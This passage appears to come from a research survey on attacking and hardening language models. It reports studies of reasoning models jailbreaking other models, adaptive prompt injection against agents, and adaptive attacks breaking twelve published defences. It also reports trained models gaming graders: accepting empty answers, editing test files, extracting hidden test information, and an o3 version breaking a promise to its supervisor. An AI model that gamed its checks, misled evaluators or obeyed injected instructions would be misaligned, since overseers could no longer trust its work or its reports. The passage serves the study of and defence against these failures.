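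GPT-Red shows what a developer can find, but an outsider would have worse access. GPT-Red often received the probabilities of the target's words and sometimes a full record of what the target did after reading the attack. It also had OpenAI's computing budget, and nobody was trying to block its account.

### Attackers that need no training

Instructions alone can also be enough to make a capable model attack another. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) tested this with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For each of 70 harmful goals, each attacker received the goal and instructions for pursuing it, then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

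The study's headline success rate of 97.14% is a percentage of goals, not conversations. For 68 of the 70 goals, at least one combination of attacker and target reached the top score. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 achieved 90% of the goals on at least one target, compared with 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13% for Qwen3 235B, which often revealed its strategy to the target or confused its role with the target's. Results varied even more by target. At least one attacker succeeded on 90% of the goals against DeepSeek-V3, 61% against GPT-4o and 2.86%, or two goals, against Claude 4 Sonnet.

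The attackers were less independent than the title suggests. Their instructions included advice on persuasion and responding to refusals, and a brief order to jailbreak the target did not seem to work. Reasoning appeared to matter, since the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, given the same instructions, drew only four top-scoring replies out of 900 on a sample of the goals. But that is only one model, so the difference could have another cause. The judges' average scores closely matched those of the three researchers on 100 replies, though the judges agreed only moderately on the exact score.

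*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an untrained attacker gains from seeing its earlier failed attempts. In each of its 21 scenarios, a target model does an office task, such as reviewing a paper or drafting replies to customers, while the attacker controls part of what the target reads. Fixed rules decided whether the target had done something forbidden, such as revealing a password. All the secrets were invented, and the models had no real tools. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its previous inputs, the target's replies and the results. The target started afresh each round.

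In the first round, the attacks succeeded in 0% of the contests against Claude Opus 4.6, 0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the fifteenth round, the figures had risen to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% and were still rising. (Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML conference gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) The same three models served as attackers, with 105 contests for each combination.

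| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so the researchers ran a control experiment on three of the scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that could not won none of 36. The sample is small and two of the 13 wins are doubtful, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A test with only one attempt would have made all three targets look almost perfectly safe.

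The attackers benefited from the target's lack of memory. In another experiment on three scenarios, they won 31 of 54 contests when the target had no memory of earlier rounds, and 17 of 54 when it did. A real attacker may be able to keep the target from remembering earlier attempts by opening a new conversation for each one.

Many of the failures were specific to one model. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. When the attack involved a false claim of authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Claude in none. Successful sequences of inputs, when replayed, worked again on the same target in 67.2% of trials but on a different target in only 11.8%, so an attacker who switches targets will usually have to search again.

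The scoring affected the results here too. The main rules counted 108 successes in 945 contests, while a broader check, which looked for forbidden text anywhere in the output, counted 152. Some of the extra cases were real leaks that the main rules had missed. In others, the target repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

### Weaker attackers against stronger targets

Panfilov and colleagues used more than 600 pairs of models to test whether an attacker must be more capable than its target to find failures in it. If so, the developers of the strongest models would have little to fear from anyone using weaker ones. The researchers removed the safety training from 22 open models and had them attack 29 targets using four published methods. Each pair had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured a model's capability by its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice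 exam.

More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe the pattern, the researchers converted each exam score and success rate p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Their typical trend across targets is

log-odds of success = 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79

For two equally capable models, this predicts success on about 31% of requests. If the attacker scores 62% on the exam and the target 85%, the gap is about −1.25 and the predicted success rate is about 5%. If this trend continues, people will also become less effective attackers as models become more capable than they are.

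The exam is only a rough guide to how well a model attacks or defends. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. More importantly, the attackers were given instructions but were not trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their trend may not hold if training can turn a weak model into a much stronger attacker.

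There is good evidence that a training process with limited access can find exploitable failures in language models. Slingshot beat a larger model after modest training, and Transluce's small investigator models succeeded against three of the leading models of 2025. Against Claude Sonnet 4, Hagendorff's reasoning models achieved only two of their 70 goals, while Transluce reported a 92% success rate. The two studies used different tasks and standards of success, so training may not explain the whole gap. Still, a model that resists persuasion by capable untrained attackers may be highly vulnerable to a small attacker trained against it. Similarly, the KataGo adversary could beat a superhuman Go program even though it could lose to a novice.

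A weak attacker needs some early successes to learn from, and these become harder to get as targets improve. It may be able to train on an easier model and then attack a harder one. Without further training, Slingshot succeeded 56.0% of the time against the closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version of the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign. But Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained on one target often do poorly against newer ones. Anyone relying on a small attacker may therefore have to retrain it for each new generation of models, with fewer early successes each time.

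## Models that learn to exploit the systems grading them

The attacks described so far were deliberate, but a developer can accidentally start the same kind of search by training a model on scores from an imperfect grader. The target is then the grader, which may be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks answers. Graders are among the helper systems that worried Gleave most.

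The training loop works like an investigator's, making answers that score above average more likely. Suppose a grader overrates long answers, and gives a long wrong answer 0.9 and three short correct ones 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is 0.6, so training makes the wrong answer more likely, but none of the correct ones. Because the training program receives only the grader's score, the loop can't distinguish a better answer from a better exploit. Scoring well without doing what the developers wanted the grader to reward is called reward hacking.

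### Too much optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens with reward models. Tracking the true quality of answers throughout training would have required a huge number of human ratings, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead, and treated its comparisons between pairs of answers as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and recorded that model's score (the proxy reward) and the gold model's score (the true reward).

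The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger selection. Gao and colleagues measured its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the selected answers differ, as a group, from what the model would normally write. To calculate it, suppose an answer scores higher than a share u of everything the model might write. The other n − 1 answers all score lower with probability u^(n−1), so selection multiplies this answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that multiplier over the selected answers. The average of ln u for the best of n answers is −1/n, which gives

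KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Measured from the unoptimised model's average, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

α describes how quickly selection improves the answers at first, and β describes how quickly further selection undoes the improvement. Both depend on the reward model. The table uses the made-up values α = 2 and β = 0.8.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL | d | True reward |
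|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | −0.84 |

The true reward peaks at 1.25, when n is about 12. By n = 1,000 almost all the improvement is gone, and by n = 10,000 the selected answers are worse than answers picked at random. The proxy reward keeps rising because the best score among more answers is higher on average, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

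Random error in the reward model explains part of the gap between the two scores. Suppose the proxy reward is the true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average will typically be only 1 point better, because half its advantage comes from the error. Errors of this kind would slow the improvement but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping. The KataGo adversary also won by reaching situations that its target's training had hardly covered.

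Larger reward models and more training data raised the true reward the search could reach, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Surprisingly, a language model with 6 billion weights exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. Gao and colleagues warn against relying on this trend, because neither model was capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately.

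### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead of choosing among its answers, and the true reward follows a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β also differ from those for choosing the best of n. With α = 2 and β = 0.8 again, the true reward peaks at about 3.6 when d is about 4.5, and returns to zero at a d of about 12.2. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so equal KL divergences don't mean equal amounts of exploitation. The two methods' results were more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy rewards, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher true reward.

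Developers often try to limit exploitation with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the model moves from its original behaviour. An answer the original model would almost never have written then has to score much better to be worth learning. Gao and colleagues found in their tests that the penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. At any given distance from the original model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, while the proxy reward was higher with it. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

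### Programs that check answers

For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares an answer with the known solution or runs tests on the answer. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The program's criteria aren't vague like a reward model's, but it may have bugs.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested how easily a search finds exploitable bugs in checkers. Ray wrote checkers with deliberate but realistic bugs and a strict version of each. The faulty mathematics checker, for example, accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct. It passed 83% of the wrong answers in the tests, and the strict version passed none. In a separate experiment, a search given only the checker's verdicts found an exploit within two queries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials, and within four queries in all of them. It found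 none in 100 trials against the strict checker.

The search picked from a fixed pool of prepared answers, and many of them must have been exploits. If the picks were independent, about three-quarters of the answers would have to work to produce 94 successes in 100 trials. The result therefore shows that a search needs little feedback when exploits are common, but it doesn't show how long a language model would take to invent one.

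Ray also ran a minimal form of reinforcement learning that only learned which prepared answers to favour. With the faulty mathematics checker, it finished with 97% of the possible reward, although only 17% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, both figures were 91%. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers the faulty checker passed from 83% to 23%, and comparing the numbers more exactly removed the remaining errors.

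A checker that insists on one format may let fewer wrong answers through, but it will also reject some correct ones. Ray found evidence of this trade-off in existing software. Of 60 answers that Ray counted as wrong, the open-source checker math-verify passed 10. All ten contained the right number but didn't present it as a final answer, so another developer might have accepted them. A stricter checker passed none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify.

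Ray did not train a language model, but others have seen language models learn to cheat the systems grading them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks graded by automatic tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both learned to edit the files containing the tests.

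### Judges that accept empty answers

Many answers are too varied for a simple program to check, so developers use a language model as the judge. It receives the question, a correct reference answer and the trained model's response, and outputs whether the response matches the reference. Comparing two answers should be easier than solving the problem.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious flaw in this arrangement when one of their training runs collapsed. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). It had stopped solving problems and wrote only stock phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. Nobody had set out to attack the judge, and the training run had received only its yes-or-no verdicts.

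The researchers then tested ten responses with no content, including punctuation marks, a blank space and opening phrases, on various judges using five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge accepted them. The worst case is the acceptance rate for the most successful response on the set of questions where it worked best.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
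| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The averages understate the danger in training. A training run shifts towards whichever empty response scores highest instead of sampling them all evenly, so the worst case is a better guide to what it could exploit. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, and these figures don't directly measure how exploitable the newer ones are.

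A larger judge was not always safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion weights judged accurately and had fairly low error rates, but error rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, attributes this to larger models solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response. In an experiment that fits this explanation, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's instructions, and Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so there must be other causes too.

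Asking the judge to reason before deciding, and taking a majority vote over five attempts, did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Retraining worked much better. The researchers took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge is in the last row of the table, and its verdicts on normal answers still closely matched people's. None of the ten test responses had appeared in its training, but they were much like the sentences that had, so the test doesn't show how well the judge would resist a new search for a different kind of exploit.

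### Is the cost only more data?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that training will exploit a fragile reward model but doubts that this matters much. In a public exchange with Gleave, Greenblatt argued that human ratings of new answers will correct each exploit in turn. The reward model only has to be right about the kind of answers the model currently gives, and a KL penalty helps keep those from changing too quickly. On this view, fragility means that developers need human ratings more often. Greenblatt added that companies already use this kind of training successfully, that it seems to need less data as models improve, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to make it more efficient.

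Gleave mostly agreed about ordinary training in which people keep rating new answers. He thought that, at worst, the model would jump from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But he argued that this training could require an enormous amount of extra data. The number of corrections needed may grow steadily with the difficulty of the task if the reward model learns a general lesson from each one, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits individually. Gleave noted that adversarial training, which also corrects a model's failures one after another, has left models vulnerable even with as many resources as is practical.

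Gao and colleagues' formula offers some support for Greenblatt. They calculated what would happen if developers trained a new reward model on fresh ratings at regular intervals, dividing a training run into k equal stages. The final true reward would rise by

βd ln k

In the earlier example, a single run to d = 12.2 ends with no improvement. Switching to a new reward model halfway through raises the final true reward to about 6.8. Each further doubling of the number of stages adds about 6.8 more, so the benefit of each extra stage shrinks. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances sum to the total distance.

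More recent work suggests that data can be a severe limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. They proved that, in a simplified model, the improvement cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, K is the KL divergence that training may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given question. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best relevant answer among them, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of ln N. Once data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for example from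 a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment like Gao's, using a 70-billion-weight gold reward model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. The logarithm of M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. On either curve, each further gain takes far more data than the last.

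These results support Gleave's concern about exponential costs, but they don't settle the argument. The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to that of the others, which rules out generalizing from some answers to others. The limit it establishes would apply even to a reward model that nobody could exploit, so making reward models more robust would not remove it. The proof also assumes that developers choose in advance which answers to compare. Greenblatt proposes collecting ratings on the model's current answers instead, a case that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

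Greenblatt also suggested that developers might avoid the problem with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gleave suspected that the exploitation would continue in a less visible form, and proposed measuring it as Gao and colleagues had. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) made this measurement for DPO and similar methods and found that they overoptimise too. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, even though there was no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave's guess looks right, although the study measured true quality by GPT-4's preferences, which have flaws of their own.

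### When people cannot judge the answer

Greenblatt's remedy depends on people recognising bad answers, which is easy when the answer is a single punctuation mark. Gleave's main reply was that the remedy stops working on tasks too complex for people to judge, because they can't provide corrections. Developers hope that AI assistants will help people judge such work, but *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that this doesn't protect against an answer that fools both the person and the assistant.

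Gleave suggested a possible solution in which a judge learns to abstain from grading unfamiliar or suspicious answers, leaving a slower process to examine them. Nobody can yet detect adversarial inputs reliably, but he thought detecting them might be much easier than building a judge that is never wrong.

A second difficulty is the speed of human rating. Gleave expected that teaching a model skills beyond those of people would take far more training than drawing out abilities it already has, and that human ratings could not keep up. Developers would then rely on a grader that doesn't need a person to rate each answer, and training would exploit it. Automatic checkers and AI judges already fill this role in mathematics and coding. Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run, in which the model answered every question with a stock phrase, shows that training can exploit such a grader. Nobody would release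 that model, so the run also supports Greenblatt's view that these failures tend to be obvious and harmless.

A subtler and more worrying failure would be a model learning to make its wrong answers more convincing to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training causes this. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages, using reward models based on human judgements. They trained another to write programs, with a reward that depended only on passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people check code. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

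Training hardly made the models more accurate, but it made human evaluators more likely to approve their work. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points for the two versions of the question-answering model, and by 14.3 points for programs. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented evidence or selected it misleadingly, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

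This evidence is now in serious doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review of the study's code, reports major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. The reviewers corrected the bugs in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They question whether this study demonstrated that training on human approval rewards misleading people, but they don't dispute the idea itself. The study's time limits also made the evaluators' job harder than a careful expert's would be. Gleave's point about tasks that people cannot judge therefore still rests mainly on an argument about incentives. Gao's experiments can't test it either, because they treated the gold model's opinion as correct by definition.

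### Learning to please the grader

The two also disagreed about what exploitation does to the model being trained. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think that rewarding an exploit until the next round of ratings corrects it would much affect how the model behaves elsewhere. Gleave was less sure. He worried that training might build up some part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might conceal that part instead of removing it. He suggested that each time developers found an exploit, they could return to an earlier copy of the model, fix the reward model, and resume training. The final model would then never have been rewarded for that exploit, though training would cost more.

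Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a lasting effect of this kind. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what the developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Stating a different preference in the prompt doesn't help much, since the model may recognise that it is being tested.

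The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows which party's wishes influence the model more.

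They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but later needs it to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
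|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards task completion hardly changed its behaviour. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it more honest, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership cared more about finishing the task. A developer who saw only the honest version might conclude that the model valued honesty, when its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded.

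The same pattern appeared in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more strongly with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its choices between any two of the other parties changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more responsive to the documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

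Redwood's two cheating models provide a more direct test of whether exploiting one grader changes a model's behaviour elsewhere. On short programming tasks, Højmark and colleagues measured how far the models shifted towards whichever of two coding styles the documents said the grader preferred. The shift was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit its tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a single exploit.

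Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of similar behaviour in newer models. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model used intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, found signs that the model was considering a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned.

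These findings are evidence against Greenblatt's view that exploitation has little effect on how a model generalises, but they don't rule it out. The trend over time comes from a single training run, most of the tasks were short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. Redwood's models also kept earning rewards for their exploit, and nobody corrected it. The experiments did not test whether correcting the exploit promptly, or using Gleave's method of returning to an earlier copy of the model, would prevent the wider change.

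## Whether patching, retraining and greater capability remove the failures

A developer who learns of an exploit can block the inputs that caused it, or change whatever made the model vulnerable. Blocking inputs is quicker, but similar inputs may still work. For example, KataGo's developer trained it to handle the cyclic attack, and researchers then beat it with a version that used a larger loop of stones.

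*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the history of memory errors in software. Bugs in programs written in languages such as C can let an attacker overwrite parts of the computer's memory. Despite decades of patches and defences, these errors still make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year. Languages such as Rust and Python avoid almost all of them by design.

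Language models have a comparable design problem. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, with no strict boundary between instructions and data. For 22 months, until July 2024, one well-known phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's models. Blocking a phrase doesn't create that boundary. The comparison fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user, whom the model is normally supposed to obey.

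Developers can also try to find attacks before criminals do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing cycle in which an attacker trained by reinforcement learning finds exploits in the company's browser agent and the company patches them. How much this helps depends on whether each patch also stops attacks that nobody has found yet.

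### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training lowers a model's average loss on a set of examples. Adversarial training lowers its loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, write the goal as choosing the model f that gives

min E[max L(f(t(x)), y)]

In this formula, x is an input, y is the correct answer, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training examples. T is the set of changes an attacker may make without altering the correct answer, and the maximum is over every change t in T. For a spam filter, T might contain every way of adding ten word fragments to a fraudulent message. The training program searches for the addition that best hides the fraud, then adjusts the filter to catch it. A different addition probably works best against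 the adjusted filter, so the program has to search again. Training on a fixed list of attacks leaves out this repeated search, and the model may learn to recognise only the attacks on the list.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues applied the method to language models they had turned into classifiers. In each round, they added 200 new attacks against the current model to a growing pool, then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

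This protection was weaker against attacks unlike those in training, which had always added text at the end of the message. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the attacker put the text slightly earlier, but no model resisted reliably when it came at the beginning. Developers cannot list every change an attacker might try, so T is always incomplete, and Zaremba and colleagues compare the result to "whack-a-mole".

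### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Researchers often test a defence with a static attack, a fixed list of inputs that fooled earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the defence's responses to adjust the inputs to that defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025, presented at USENIX Security 2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

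The defences belong to four families:

- Prompting defences change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt found by optimisation. The attacks reached at least 95% against all three.
- Training defences teach the model to resist attacks collected or generated beforehand. The attacks succeeded in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, which had allowed only 2% of static attacks.
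- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, the attacks reached at least 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, but 71% against PIGuard.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel checks whether suspicious text stops a model from repeating a hidden key, and the attacks bypassed it every time. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's real request, and raises an alarm if the model takes any of the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time before the attacker knew MELON's design and 95% afterwards.

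The defences were tested on different tasks, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The attackers' access also varied. One attack on RPO used gradients. Another method used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, with scores based partly on the probabilities of the target's words. In the search used against the filters, MELON and several other defences, a language model read the results of earlier inputs and proposed new ones. It also had access to a filter's confidence score, which a real service might hide.

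The table covers the defences that the researchers tested by search on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and reads material that may contain hidden instructions. It gives the share of 80 test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. The search could make up to 800 queries per case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
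|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, while the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A defence tested only with the static attack on that model would appear to stop every attack even if it did nothing. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would also raise the success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't run one.

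PIGuard's better result came with a large drop in the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent completed 74% of these tasks with no defence and 39% when PIGuard filtered its input. A filter that blocks this much legitimate work will also stop some attacks, and the researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if adjusted to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

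More than 500 people also attacked some of these defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise their attacks. They defeated every challenge, though most attempts failed. On defended versions of GPT-5 Mini, only about 0.2% to 1.3% of submissions worked.

The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the contestants, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Automated search was therefore about as good as a dedicated individual, but a developer who relied on it alone would have missed failures that the contestants found.

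### What unlimited computing leaves open

Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can defeat it by running a group of GPUs for a day. This approach is standard in security research, but it doesn't show whether a defence would deter someone with a small budget, or delay an attack long enough for the developer to notice it.

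Spotlighting added almost nothing to the attacker's work on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the cases where the search failed, so they understate the effort, particularly for PIGuard.

The study also left out "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, which come closer to removing the weakness, because the attacks were certain to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. In these systems, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so hidden instructions in that text cannot add new actions. Nasr and colleagues point out that this design suits only some tasks. For example, an agent asked to read its user's email and do whatever each message requires cannot plan its actions in advance.

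### Putting a stronger attacker in the training loop

The three training defences that Nasr and colleagues broke trained the model on attacks that did not keep adapting to it. GPT-Red, the attacking model that OpenAI trained against a changing group of defenders, makes a more demanding form of adversarial training possible. In small controlled experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that models became robust faster, and ended up more robust, when the attacker learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

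*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) suggests one reason for this design. In that work, an attacker trained alone settled on a few patterns, while one trained alongside a defender kept producing varied attacks. A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to refuse everything, so *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the defender on harmless requests and rewards it for helping with them.

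OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and held back the most successful half of one set for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted these and other unseen attacks and tasks between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Resistance to one difficult class of attack rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in scenarios from a 2025 contest, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had submitted in the contest, but nobody had adapted those attacks to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness "remains far from solved".

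The sub-4% result came from an adaptive attack, but by the same attacker that had supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training. A different attacker might find other failures. *Climbing the Hill* tested one, a model with only 4 billion weights that had access only to the targets' outputs. It trained against a series of increasingly robust models, ending with two from the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra. The table shows its success rate on 560 prompt-injection cases.

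| Target | Used in training the attacker | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | No | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | No | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | No | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | No | 71.4% | 95.4% |

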